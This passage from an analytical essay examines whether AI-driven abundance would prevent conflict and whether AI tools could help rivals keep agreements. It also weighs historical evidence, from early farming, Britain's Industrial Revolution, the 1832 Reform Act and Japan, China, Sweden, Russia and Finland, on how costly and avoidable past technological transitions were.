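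Drexler recognises that the logarithm is an imperfect guide. He points out that most people would be far more eager to double an income of \$100,000 than a windfall of \$100 million. This helps his case, because it makes the second half of an enormous total less tempting than the formula implies. But he adds that the argument works only if leaders treat the whole expansion as a single decision. Hundredfold growth over twenty years is about 26 percent a year. If two governments looked only one year ahead, fighting over that year's growth would be worthwhile with about a 55 percent chance of winning. The gradual change that Altman finds reassuring would therefore weaken the abundance argument, unless leaders understood early how much they stood to lose.

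### Power, status and security

The argument also assumes that what people fight over will become abundant. Tyssedal argues in *The Mirage of Abundance* (*Journal of Social Philosophy*) that AI cannot end scarcity. One economic reason to agree is that decisions about resources depend on relative prices. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) makes this point, and adds that when one good becomes cheaper relative to another, the second becomes more expensive relative to the first. If machines can make almost everything, whatever they can't reproduce will limit further growth and rise in relative price. For example, a perfect copy of a painting doesn't satisfy a collector, partly because owning the original is a mark of status.

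This kind of competition need not be dangerous. Collectors rarely become violent, and a person who fails to win status in one field can look for it in another. Rivals for power don't have that option, because two governments can't both dominate the same region. Security is also relative, so if two hostile countries each acquire a thousand times as many weapons, neither is safer from the other, even though both are wealthier.

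Drexler partly concedes this. He thinks great abundance would somewhat reduce rivalry over status, because everyone could live very well even if some were far richer than others. But he says the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". He also claims that a stable defence is possible even between countries with very unequal resources, so one country's wealth need not threaten another. He does not demonstrate this, and says it needs further investigation.

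The abundance argument depends on that claim because it compares gambling for the whole with keeping a *secure* half. A government can accept half of an enormous total and live in peace if defence is easier than attack. But if attack is easier, a rival could use its half to build an army and take the rest. The government might then fight for the whole out of fear, and more wealth would not remove that motive.

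Some historical evidence suggests that prosperity makes countries safer. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research linking higher incomes with more spending on safety, a lower likelihood of war and a better chance of democracy. But they also expect a rapid burst of new technology to raise the risk of global catastrophe for many years. Prosperity would have time to make countries safer if it came before the new weapons, but neither they nor Drexler can guarantee that order.

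### AI as an aid to agreement

AI might provide some of the security that wealth can't. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several ways it could help rivals reach and keep agreements.

AI could make the transition gentler by making treaties easier to monitor. All the major countries would probably prefer that nobody develop biological weapons, but a treaty banning them is very hard to verify and enforce. An AI inspector could search a laboratory's records and report only whether the laboratory had broken the treaty, without exposing its commercial or military secrets. Both sides would still have to trust the inspector's software, which its maker or an intruder might have altered. A government might also accept such a system for the sake of peace and then use it to find dissidents, since an AI that can search vast amounts of data for a hidden weapons programme can search for people too.

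Better forecasts could prevent wars that begin because both sides expect to win. In the example of hundredfold growth, two rivals would both choose to fight only if each put its own chances of winning above 87 percent, and at least one of them would be badly mistaken. A forecasting system with a long record of success might convince that side of its mistake before it went to war. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in early 2025, the best human forecasters still outperformed AI, though the two writers expect that to change. But an accurate forecast could also make war more likely if a strong government had been holding back out of doubt and learned that it was almost certain to win.

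Leaders would also have to believe the forecast. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. This is encouraging evidence that AI can correct false beliefs, but it also gives people reason to be suspicious, because such a system may be able to persuade them of falsehoods too. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people will respond by stubbornly dismissing sound advice along with propaganda.

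In a negotiation, a government may have to reveal a secret to reach a good agreement, even though revealing it could weaken its position. AI delegates could exchange both sides' secrets, work out a deal, report only the terms and forget the rest.

The most ambitious proposal is to make promises binding. Two countries could verifiably build the terms of a treaty into their automated armies, or give a neutral "treaty bot" the power to enforce it. If this worked, it would make Drexler's half secure. But an agreement that nobody can break may last long after both sides regret it. The same technology would also let a government bind itself to a threat, such as retaliating with weapons of mass destruction even if doing so ruined its own country. Such threats might deter attacks, but the government couldn't call off the retaliation after a false alarm. Blackmail is another danger, because reckless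 groups can make threats that no one would believe from a government that values its people's lives.

MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start building and testing forecasting and deal-making tools now, so that they are in wide use by the time an intelligence explosion is under way. Tools for advice and forecasting could plausibly be ready early, since neither requires a government to give up control. Binding treaties between automated armies are harder, because a system that could police the armies will probably not exist much before they do, and governments would need years of experience with it before they trusted it with their survival.

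## What earlier technological transitions cost

Altman's reassurance about jobs relies on the Industrial Revolution, after which people found new things to do, but often these were the children and grandchildren of those who had lost their work. In *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, the writer David Manheim extends this objection to health and violence. He accepts that technology has made human lives longer, freer and richer in the long run, but he doesn't think this shows that a big new technology will be good for the people alive when it arrives.

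### Manheim's argument and his odds

Manheim's two main examples are farming and industry. Farming produced more food, but he says it also brought roughly ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives, while rulers gained from larger populations and the wars these made possible. Industry gave consumers cheap goods, but workers in the new towns faced dangerous machinery, pollution and disease. He claims that in both cases the great majority of the people immediately affected lost out, and only later generations gained.

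Manheim offers 2:1 odds, or a probability of about two-thirds, that AI will follow this pattern. His estimate assumes that transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, agree that the world got at least a moderately good future with superintelligence in 2040. In that case, he expects widespread agreement that AI was clearly doing more harm than good for some period along the way.

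Manheim's odds exclude futures in which superintelligence turns out badly or nobody builds it. If a moderately good future has an even chance, his prediction accounts for a third of the total probability. The harmful period could also be short, and the harm could be unemployment instead of war. Manheim says he is not very confident even in this limited forecast. He can imagine superintelligence arriving so fast that it sets up a basic income before it eliminates any jobs, though he thinks this sounds like science fiction.

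He also argues that a quiet start is weak evidence that a transition will be gentle. Farming first brought more food, and industry first brought jobs and cheap goods. The serious harm came later, as populations grew, towns filled up and power shifted. AI that has so far mostly helped its users would fit the same pattern.

Manheim admits that he began with farming and industry because they gave him the idea. To find more cases, he asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations, and it added writing, iron, and a combination of electricity, computing and telecommunications. When he asked about their near-term effects, it listed mostly benefits. He then asked whether one could plausibly argue that each had harmed most of the people affected, and it produced such an argument. He concedes that this was a leading question. The added cases therefore do little to test his claim.

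### What farming did to health

Children who are hungry or often ill grow less, so the height of adult skeletons is a rough record of conditions in childhood. In the 1980s, researchers found that people in many regions became shorter after they took up farming, and that their bones showed more signs of disease. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that most later studies agree. Crops supplied a narrower range of nutrients than hunting and gathering, a failed harvest could cause famine, and infections spread more easily in permanent villages.

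*Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review of 14 analyses that found a decline in height with the shift to farming in populations from Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the Americas. But in some regions people grew slightly taller before a long decline, and in others height stayed the same or rose. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) measured 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe. They found stunted growth after farming arrived, followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

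Diet and disease may not explain the whole decline in height. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* predicted the height of ancient Europeans from their DNA, and predicted height also fell sharply when farming arrived. Many early European farmers descended from Near Eastern migrants, so comparing forager and farmer skeletons in Europe partly compares two different populations. Migration doesn't explain declines where local people took up farming themselves, as in much of the Americas.

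Smaller bodies don't necessarily mean worse lives either. In the central Mediterranean, people became smaller while the population grew. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests that their bodies may have put less energy into growth and more into having children at shorter intervals. Signs of disease are ambiguous too. Illness takes time to mark bone, so a child who survived an illness for years may have a more damaged skeleton than one who died of it within days. Overall, there is good evidence that farming worsened childhood health in many places, but much weaker evidence that it shortened lives everywhere for ten thousand years.

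Manheim's claim that farming increased the scale of violence is harder to check. At Talheim in Germany, archaeologists found a pit containing 34 early farmers who were killed around 5000 BC. But many people buried at Jebel Sahaba in Sudan more than 13,000 years ago, before farming, also had weapon wounds. Such sites show that both foragers and farmers killed in groups, but not which did so more often. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that violence fell overall after farming began. Manheim replies that Pinker relies on evidence from modern hunter-gatherers, who may be more violent than foragers were before farming because they face fierce competition for land.

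Farming is also an odd precedent for a fast transition, because it took thousands of years to spread and most farmers had never known another life. Many would not have existed without it, since farming supported far more people than foraging did. One commenter on Manheim's essay argued that by AD 1000 there were probably more well-off people than there had been people of any kind in 10,000 BC. Manheim answered that this is little comfort to people whose own lives get worse. If AI caused a similar decline within a decade, nearly everyone affected would remember having had a better life.

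### Wages in industrial Britain

Britain's Industrial Revolution was fast enough for people to notice, and it left much better records than earlier transitions. *Engels' pause*, by the economic historian Robert Allen (2009), compares output per worker with real wages, or what a worker's pay could buy. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers.

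Allen argues that the new technology created a huge demand for capital, such as mills, machines and housing, that savings could not meet. Capital became scarce, and the profit rate rose from about 10 percent to over 20 percent by mid-century. Capital owners invested part of their extra income until there was enough capital for the new methods, and wages then started to rise along with output. Allen tested this account by simulating the economy. Neither output nor inequality grew without the faster technical progress, and wages kept up with output when he removed only population growth. In his model, the pause in wage growth required both new technology and a fast-growing population, which added to the demand for equipment.

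Estimates of how long and deep the pause in wage growth was depend on the prices used for workers' food, rent and clothing. The 12 percent figure comes from the historian Charles Feinstein. Gregory Clark, using different prices, concluded that workers gained more from industrialisation than owners did. *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) gives these and other estimates, including one by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf.

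| Estimate | Change, 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay data with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts's correction | 39% |

Clark's figures leave no gap to explain. Allen replies that a price index combining the best parts of Feinstein's and Clark's is much closer to Feinstein's, and that even Clark's series contains a pause, though a milder one. Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer the higher estimates.

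Crafts disagrees with Allen about who received the gains. British factories made cotton cloth and other goods whose prices were falling, while workers spent much of their pay on food. Wages could therefore rise faster relative to the price of what workers made than to the price of what they ate. The right prices for calculating how national income was divided are those of what the country produced, and using them, Crafts finds that labour's share was 61 percent in 1770 and 59 percent in 1840. Profits did grow as a share of income, but at the expense of landlords. This weakens the claim that machines transferred income from workers to owners. Even so, on Crafts's own figures, the purchasing power of wages rose by less than 12 percent in the fifty years to 1820.

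Manheim needs to show that people were harmed, though, and a slow rise doesn't show that. Crafts points out that Britain's rapid population growth between 1770 and 1820 would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries. If industry prevented that fall, the average worker may have been better off than without it, even during the pause. But industry may have caused some of the population growth by creating jobs that let people marry earlier.

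Averages also hide the workers whom machines ruined. Handloom weavers' pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, after machine spinning had given them plenty of cheap yarn to weave, but by 1830 power looms had driven it back to 75. The number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Their history fits Manheim's pattern of early benefits followed by harm, but they were a small minority of the workforce. Manheim overstates how many people worked in the new industries. He says that over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840, whereas Crafts reports that textiles, metals and machine-making employed 13.4 percent of workers in 1851.

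### Early death in the towns

Wages also don't measure the risk of dying young. In the 1840s the statistician William Farr calculated that life expectancy at birth was about 45 years in rural Surrey and 26 in Liverpool. Infections spread through crowded houses and dirty water, and small children were the most likely to die of them. These deaths are the best support for Manheim's claim about industry, because higher pay in the towns could not compensate a child who died there.

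Large cities had been deadly since Roman times, as another commenter on Manheim's essay noted, and industry drew more people into them. If life expectancy were 45 years in the country and 30 in towns, and the share of children born in towns rose from 30 to 50 percent, average life expectancy would fall from 40.5 to 37.5 years even if no place became less healthy. In fact, some towns did become less healthy, because housing grew much faster than drainage. Manheim acknowledges that sanitation reduced deaths later in the century, after the physician John Snow traced a London cholera outbreak to a water pump in 1854.

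### Violence against machines

Mechanisation also provoked violence directly. From 1811 the Luddites, mostly skilled textile workers, broke knitting frames, shearing machines and power looms in the English Midlands and North. Many objected less to machinery than to employers who used it to cut pay and sell shoddy goods. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent thousands of soldiers. Probably a few dozen people died, mostly rioters shot by guards or hanged by the courts, though Luddites also murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall.

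The Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, named after the signature "Captain Swing" on many of the rioters' threatening letters, were much larger. Farm labourers and local craftsmen carried out more than 3,000 attacks across 45 counties, burning barns, looting, and smashing threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times, so farmers needed far fewer workers.

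A bad harvest, poverty and news of revolutions abroad also contributed to the riots. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to isolate the effect of the machines. They searched newspaper advertisements and farming surveys for threshing machines and matched them with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1 percent of parishes where they found a machine and 13.6 percent of those where they found none.

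This difference alone doesn't prove that the machines caused riots. Farmers who feared riots might have avoided buying them, or something else might have encouraged both machines and unrest. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on light soil instead of heavy clay. Clay-rich parishes had fewer machines for this reason, which farmers could not control. They also had fewer riots in 1830, although in earlier decades they had been about as peaceful as other parishes. Caprettini and Voth attribute the difference in riots to the difference in machines, which is valid only if soil affected riots solely through the machines. The comparison with earlier decades also relies on fairly few recorded incidents.

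On this method, each additional machine led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with about 0.4 in a simple comparison of parishes. The larger figure is probably far too high for the effect of one machine. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but Caprettini and Voth had found advertisements for the machines in only 36 of those parishes, about one in nine. If they missed machines at the same rate everywhere, each one they found represents about nine actual machines, and the effect of a single machine drops to roughly 0.7 riots, which is still large compared with the average of 0.3 per parish.

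The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those closer to them, where workers could look for other jobs. It was also stronger where landowners had enclosed common land on which labourers had grazed animals. Caprettini and Voth call these comparisons suggestive because they could not apply the soil method to them. Their earlier working paper, *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that new technology and patents spread more slowly for decades in areas where riots had occurred.

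The Swing rioters attacked property and are not known to have killed anyone. Courts passed 252 death sentences, but the government carried out only a small fraction. The riots are good evidence that a machine can cause widespread unrest when it quickly takes away a region's main source of winter pay, but they do little to support de Garis's prediction of a civil war. Caprettini and Voth note that widespread unrest over machines has been rare, partly because more recent machines have usually displaced smaller groups more gradually.

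### How much war to blame on technology

Far more people have died in wars than in riots over machines, so the death toll of past technological transitions depends heavily on which wars to include. If a war would not have happened without a technology, all of its deaths count toward the toll. If the war would have happened anyway but the technology made it deadlier, only the additional deaths count. If the war would have gone much the same without the technology, none of its deaths count.

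Printing may have been a partial cause of Europe's wars of religion. Manheim rejects ChatGPT's suggestion that printing did little harm, because religious division, propaganda and war followed it. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, likewise says that printing catalysed the Reformation, the Protestant break with the Catholic Church, by making ideas cheap to copy. Printed pamphlets helped Martin Luther's criticisms spread after 1517, and church authorities might otherwise have contained them. But the Hussites of Bohemia fought a religious war against Catholic armies from 1419 to 1434, before Gutenberg's press. The worst of the later wars, the Thirty Years' War, began in 1618, more than 160 years after printing arrived, and Catholic France eventually fought alongside Protestant Sweden. By then rulers were also fighting over territory and power, so printing can't account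 for all the deaths.

Britain was industrialising during the Napoleonic Wars, but mills and steam engines did not start them, and soldiers still fought mostly with muskets, cannon and horses. The wars may have made industrialisation look worse for workers than it was. Some economists attribute part of the period's wage stagnation to wartime food prices and bad harvests. Allen thinks these made little difference, since his model produces the stagnation without them.

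In the world wars, industry was mainly a means of fighting. Railways and factories allowed governments to arm, move and feed millions of soldiers for years, so running out of supplies no longer ended a stalemate. Industry was arguably also a partial cause. In 1914 army plans depended on railway timetables, and generals feared that the side that mobilised second would lose, though historians disagree about how much this contributed to the war. In 1941 Japan went to war with the United States partly to secure oil for its industry and navy. But industrialisation did not cause the German and Japanese governments' ambitions.

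Even the number of additional deaths is uncertain. One commenter on Manheim's essay posted chatbot estimates of about 150,000 combat deaths a year in the Napoleonic Wars and 2.4 million a year in the First World War. Another pointed out that the list omitted the Taiping Rebellion, with 1.4 to 2.1 million deaths a year, though that figure includes civilians. As with de Garis's graph, the omission exaggerates the role of modern weapons. Genocide doesn't depend on industry either. The Nazis used railways and gas chambers, but they also shot well over a million Jews, and in Rwanda in 1994, killers armed mostly with machetes murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days.

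### Technologies that cost little

Manheim grants that some technologies were good from the start. His main examples are vaccines and sanitation, and he adds refrigeration, washing machines and bicycles. He thinks technologies that benefit people directly tend to do little harm. Those that change production or coordination, or give some groups more power, tend to help the already powerful first and hurt others.

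Vaccinating a child protects both the child and other people who might have caught the disease from the child. Serious harm has come mostly from faulty vaccines, such as batches of polio vaccine in 1955 that still contained live virus. But when the Brazilian government made smallpox vaccination compulsory in 1904, people in Rio de Janeiro rioted and about thirty died. Their main grievance was compulsion, so the harm depended on how the government introduced the vaccine as well as on the vaccine itself.

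Sanitation also did harm when people drained waste from their homes without protecting their water supply. In the 1840s Londoners replaced cesspits with drains that emptied into the Thames, from which many of them drank, and this probably worsened the cholera epidemic of 1848 and 1849. A commenter on Manheim's essay claims that sanitation caused most modern poverty by letting populations grow faster than their food supply. The commenter gives no evidence, and Manheim is doubtful without any.

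Electrification is a better test of the rule, because it reorganised factories and so should have caused serious harm. Shocks and fires killed some people, but most households that got electric light and power benefited quickly, and no mass movement formed to destroy the generators. Manheim replies that electricity without computing was a much smaller revolution than industry. Yet his list of harmful technologies combines electricity with telephones, computers and the internet. Whether electrification counts for or against him depends on whether it is grouped with those technologies.

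Manheim's rule is mainly useful for asking who gains first. An AI system that provides a cure every clinic can afford resembles a vaccine, but the same system could also let an employer do without workers or a government do without soldiers, in which case it would also resemble the technologies he expects to cause harm.

### What so few cases can support

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. With few cases, a standard estimate is Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that every possible rate was equally likely before anyone looked. If $s$ of $n$ past transitions harmed most of the people who lived through them, the chance that the next one will is

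$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

If one accepts Manheim's reading of farming and industry, $s$ and $n$ are both 2, and the chance is 75 percent. Adding vaccines, sanitation and electrification as harmless cases raises $n$ to 5 and lowers the chance to 43 percent. The choice of cases changes the estimate more than almost anything one could learn about them. On the same assumptions, the 95 percent range for the underlying rate is 29 to 99 percent with two cases and 12 to 78 percent with five. Manheim's estimate of two-thirds is inside both ranges, so the data can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

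The choice of cases also affects forecasts of how long the harm will last. Manheim notes that the bad period lasted about 10,000 years for farming and 100 for industry, and suggests that AI might continue the trend with a single terrible year. But two cases are consistent with many different trends. *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* uses much the same history to guess that the AI transition will take decades, since farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries. Manheim also asks whether AI should be compared to a new technology or to the appearance of a more intelligent species. If the species comparison is right, farming and industry are poor guides to how long the harm will last or how severe it will be.

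Earlier technologies did not always benefit people from the start, so the historical record gives no grounds for assuming that AI will. The record is much weaker evidence about violence. Riots over threshing machines killed far fewer people than wars fought by industrial means, and there is no reliable count of the deaths that would not have happened without farming or without industry. A forecast of a violent transition therefore requires evidence about who would fight over AI and why.

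## How much of the historical cost was avoidable

Riots, hunger and early death accompanied industrialisation in Britain, but that doesn't show whether people could have avoided them. Nobody can rerun the Industrial Revolution with different laws, so the nearest substitute is to compare societies that faced similar technology with different institutions and suffered different amounts of harm. These comparisons are most informative when the societies were otherwise alike, which countries rarely are. It also helps to know how a better policy could have prevented violence, which economists have worked out in most detail for the right to vote.

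### Votes as a binding promise

Between 1832 and 1928, the British Parliament extended the vote from about 3 percent of the English population to nearly all adults, even though the people in power could expect poorer voters to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution, because nothing else they could offer was believable. Their other promises faced a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it.

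In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that can threaten revolution only in some years, perhaps when a slump has brought people onto the streets. A revolution always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy and leaves the elite with nothing. The elite can tax itself and pay the poor when they threaten revolution, but the poor know the payments will stop once the threat passes. Giving the poor the vote lets them set taxes even in years when they can't threaten revolution.

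Suppose four-fifths of the people are poor and earn 50 a year each, while the rest earn 300, so the average income is 100. The highest workable tax is 40 percent, because above that the rich would move their wealth into activities the state can't tax. If everyone pays this tax and shares the revenue equally, a poor person ends up with 70. A revolution destroys half the economy and leaves each poor person with 62.5. The poor therefore prefer the tax every year to a revolution, but they prefer a revolution to having no tax.

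Let $q$ be the chance that the poor can threaten revolution in any given year, and suppose they value each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's. If the elite keeps power and pays only under threat, the poor get 70 now and an average of $50 + 20q$ in later years. As a weighted average over time, this is worth

$$0.1 \times 70 + 0.9\,(50 + 20q) = 52 + 18q$$

a year. It exceeds the 62.5 from revolution only if $q$ is above 0.58. When threats are more frequent than that, payments alone will keep the peace. When they are rarer, the elite has to share power, which leaves a rich person with 220 instead of nothing.

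So people who can rarely threaten revolution are, oddly, more likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany introduced social insurance but kept real power with the elite, while Britain and France extended the vote. Germany had the largest socialist party in Europe in the late 19th century, and workers in Britain and France were less organised.

All the destruction in this model is avoidable, since both sides do better under democracy than after a revolution. But the model assumes that the elite can't take the vote back, can't use soldiers against the poor, and knows when a threat is real. It also assumes that taxes can transfer enough to the poor. If the highest workable tax in the example were 20 percent, democracy would give a poor person only 60, and no offer from the elite would prevent a revolution.

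Acemoglu and Robinson consider reasons other than fear of revolution why elites might have given way. Enlightenment ideas may have changed their values, but those ideas had spread across Europe long before the Swedish and German elites acted on them. Politicians may also have hoped that grateful new voters would support them. The British Conservatives lost the election of 1868 just after extending the vote, but that doesn't rule out this motive, because they may have guessed wrong. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first British reform, said he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". This doesn't prove that he feared revolution, because he was trying to persuade aristocrats to give up power and had good reason to talk about revolution whatever his own motives were.

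### The Great Reform Act of 1832

Grey's reform gave seats to growing industrial cities such as Manchester, which previously had none, and raised the electorate to between 4 and 6 percent of the English population. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) used the Swing riots, which peaked between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, to test whether fear of revolution helped the reform pass. The 1831 election was in effect a referendum on reform. The Whigs, one of the two main groups in Parliament, and a few Radicals supported it, and the Tories opposed it.

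Aidt and Franck counted how many of 2,818 riots took place within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They compared these counts with the share of seats that reformers won in 1831, controlling for earlier election results, patronage, occupations and other local differences. Each additional riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share. Overall, that share rose from 42.9 to 56.6 percent. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this rise to the riots, but the average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which by their estimate would account for only about a third.

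Riots might have been more common where voters were already turning against the Tories, or where voters were most loyal to the party. To deal with this, Aidt and Franck used travel time from Sevenoaks in Kent, where the riots began before spreading along the roads. Travel time predicts how many riots a constituency had, and local politics could not have affected it. With this method, each riot added 2.5 points, enough to account for more than the entire rise.

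The method is valid only if distance from Sevenoaks affected votes solely through the riots. Places near Sevenoaks are also near London, but Aidt and Franck account for that. They find that riots don't predict how these constituencies voted in 1826, 1830 or 1835, which suggests that the rioting districts didn't simply favor the Whigs already. But when they add latitude and longitude to the analysis, distance from Sevenoaks becomes a weak predictor of riots. A test designed for weak predictors still finds that riots had an effect, so the evidence that they helped the reformers is stronger than the evidence for how much they helped.

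Aidt and Franck conclude that the reformers would not have won their election majority without the riots, and that reform would still have come, "but not in 1832". The election was one of five points at which the bill could have failed. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, a later paper by Aidt and Franck, examines an earlier point, the House of Commons vote of March 1831, which the bill won by 302 to 301. Rural riots made no detectable difference to how members voted. Urban violence had some influence, but petitions and peaceful meetings had more. Members from counties that would gain seats were also more likely to vote for the bill.

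The two studies are compatible, because voters living among burning barns had more to fear than members of Parliament, most of whom lived elsewhere. But in the second study, fear of revolution is one cause among several. When a bill passes by a single vote, almost anything that moved two members was decisive, so calling any one cause decisive means little.

The act also does not fit the theory well. The farm labourers who rioted did not get the vote, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model, a reform that leaves the poor outnumbered gives them no credible promise. Aidt and Franck suggest that the reform satisfied middle-class dissidents who might otherwise have led the labourers in a revolution. If so, Parliament reduced the risk of revolution without compensating the labourers whom threshing machines had hurt. Two years later, the reformed Parliament made poor relief harder to get.

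### Japan and China under foreign pressure

Britain reformed after decades of industrial growth at home, while China and Japan met industrial technology as a military threat from abroad. British warships, some of them steam-powered, helped defeat China in the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, and an American squadron that included steamships arrived in 1853 to demand that Japan open its ports. Both governments lost prestige, and both countries then had civil wars.

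In China, Hong Xiuquan, who believed he was the younger brother of Jesus, led the Taiping Rebellion against the Qing dynasty from 1850 to 1864. In Japan, lords from the south-west overthrew the shogun, the country's military ruler, in 1868. They governed in the name of the young Meiji emperor and began to industrialise. Supporters of the shogun fought on for over a year in the Boshin War. In 1877, discontented members of the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, fought the new government in the Satsuma Rebellion.

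| Conflict | Estimated deaths | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Taiping Rebellion, 1850–1864 | 10 to 30 million (some estimates are far higher) | 2 to 7% |
| Boshin War, 1868–1869 | 8,000 to 14,000 | 0.02 to 0.04% |
| Satsuma Rebellion, 1877 | 11,000 to 20,000 | 0.03 to 0.06% |

All these figures are rough, but even with the lowest estimate for China and the highest for Japan, China lost more than twenty times as large a share of its people as Japan did.

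Some of Japan's good fortune was due to policy, because its leaders made bargains that gave people with armies a reason not to fight. In 1868 commanders on both sides negotiated the surrender of Edo, now Tokyo, which had about a million inhabitants, and so avoided a battle there. The victors spared the shogun's life and let his family keep a large estate. When the government abolished the lords' domains in 1871, it gave the lords generous incomes and took over their debts.

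The samurai did less well. At first the government kept paying their hereditary stipends, which took around a third of its revenue. In 1873 it began to conscript commoners, and in 1876 it forced the samurai to exchange their stipends for bonds that paid most of them much less. The Satsuma Rebellion followed within months, and the conscripts defeated it. This is the same commitment problem that Acemoglu and Robinson describe, because the samurai could count on being paid only while the state needed them as warriors. A more generous settlement might have prevented the rebellion, though it would have left less money for railways, schools and the army.

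Similar bargains might not have prevented many of the deaths in China's Taiping Rebellion. The rebellion began about ten years before the Qing government tried to adopt Western industry, so poor industrial policy did not cause those deaths. China's population had more than doubled in a century, land was scarce, and many Chinese resented the dynasty's Manchu rulers as foreign. The war also lasted fourteen years in some of the most densely farmed country in the world, which helps explain the deaths from famine and disease. It is also hard to see what compromise a Qing official could have offered the rebellion's leader, who claimed a divine mission to destroy the dynasty.

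Japan had other advantages that the Qing could not have copied. It was smaller and easier to govern. Both sides respected the emperor's authority, so a samurai could abandon the shogun without feeling like a traitor. The Western powers were often busy elsewhere, with wars in the Crimea, India and the United States. Japanese leaders had also seen what happened to China in the Opium War, a warning that China itself did not have.

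The comparison also depends on how many years it covers. Japanese industry later equipped the armies that invaded China in 1937, and that war killed perhaps 10 to 20 million Chinese. It would be unreasonable to blame all those deaths on reforms made two generations earlier, but a transition that does little harm at home may still greatly harm neighbouring countries.

### Sweden, Russia and Finland

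Sweden and Russia both industrialised late and quickly, under conservative rulers who distrusted democracy. In Sweden, a Conservative government accepted votes for all men in elections to one chamber of parliament in a reform of 1907 to 1909, while rules that favoured the wealthy kept the other chamber in Conservative hands. The Conservatives gave up those rules after large workers' protests in late 1918, and hardly anyone died during these reforms.

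In Russia, Tsar Nicholas II promised an elected parliament during the revolution of 1905. In 1907 he dissolved it and changed the electoral law on his own authority to favour landowners. Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that an elite can't withdraw the vote in this way. The regime fell in 1917, and the civil war that followed killed an estimated 7 to 12 million people, most of them through hunger and disease.

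Russia and Sweden differed in too many other ways for us to conclude that the tsar could have saved those lives by keeping his word. Russia lost nearly two million soldiers in the First World War, and the regime collapsed under the strain, while Sweden stayed neutral. Swedish farmers had been free for centuries and had their own representatives in parliament, whereas many Russian peasants had been serfs until 1861. More than a million Swedes had also emigrated, mostly to America, and many of them were poor people who might otherwise have joined the protests.

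Finland is a better match for Sweden. Sweden ruled it until 1809, and it kept its Swedish laws and Lutheran church under the tsars. In 1906 it gave the vote to all adults, including women, well before Sweden did. Yet in 1918 a civil war between socialists and conservatives killed about 38,000 Finns, more than 1 percent of the population. The tsar had repeatedly dissolved the Finnish parliament and blocked its laws, so winning the vote had brought workers little. When Russian authority collapsed, Finland also had no army or police force that both sides trusted. The vote probably prevents revolt only if the elected parliament can deliver what people voted for.

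Violence abroad also contributed to Sweden's peaceful outcome. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, the revolutions in Russia and Germany helped force the Swedish Conservatives to give way. Japan had similarly learned from China's defeat. These cases are therefore not independent. Russia could not have had Sweden's peaceful outcome just by adopting Swedish policies, because Russia's rulers had not yet seen an equally frightening example abroad.

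Two pairs of countries are also too few to rule out luck. If chance alone decided which country in each pair suffered less, the more conciliatory country would still do better in both pairs one time in four. With five pairs, it would do better in all five one time in 32, provided the pairs were chosen without knowing the results. But historians notice Japan and China because their outcomes were so different. A fair sample would have to include compromise that failed, as in Finland, and repression that worked, as when the British government crushed the Luddites and no revolution followed.

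Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution prompted reform in Britain in 1832, elsewhere in 19th-century Europe, and in Africa. This supports the claim that frightened elites make concessions, but it doesn't show how many deaths those concessions prevented.

The paired cases show that a country can industrialise rapidly under foreign pressure without millions of deaths at home, since Japan did so with some tens of thousands. They also include specific bargains, such as buying out the lords, that other governments could try. We can't infer from them what fraction of the Taiping deaths a wiser government would have prevented.

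### Scheidel's case against peaceful reform

Buying out powerful losers is different from sharing wealth widely. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* that only four kinds of catastrophe have substantially reduced economic inequality since the Stone Age: wars of mass mobilisation, transformative revolutions, the collapse of states, and plagues. If he is right, governments would be unlikely to spread the gains from a new technology unless a disaster forced them to, which weakens one part of the case for a gentle transition.

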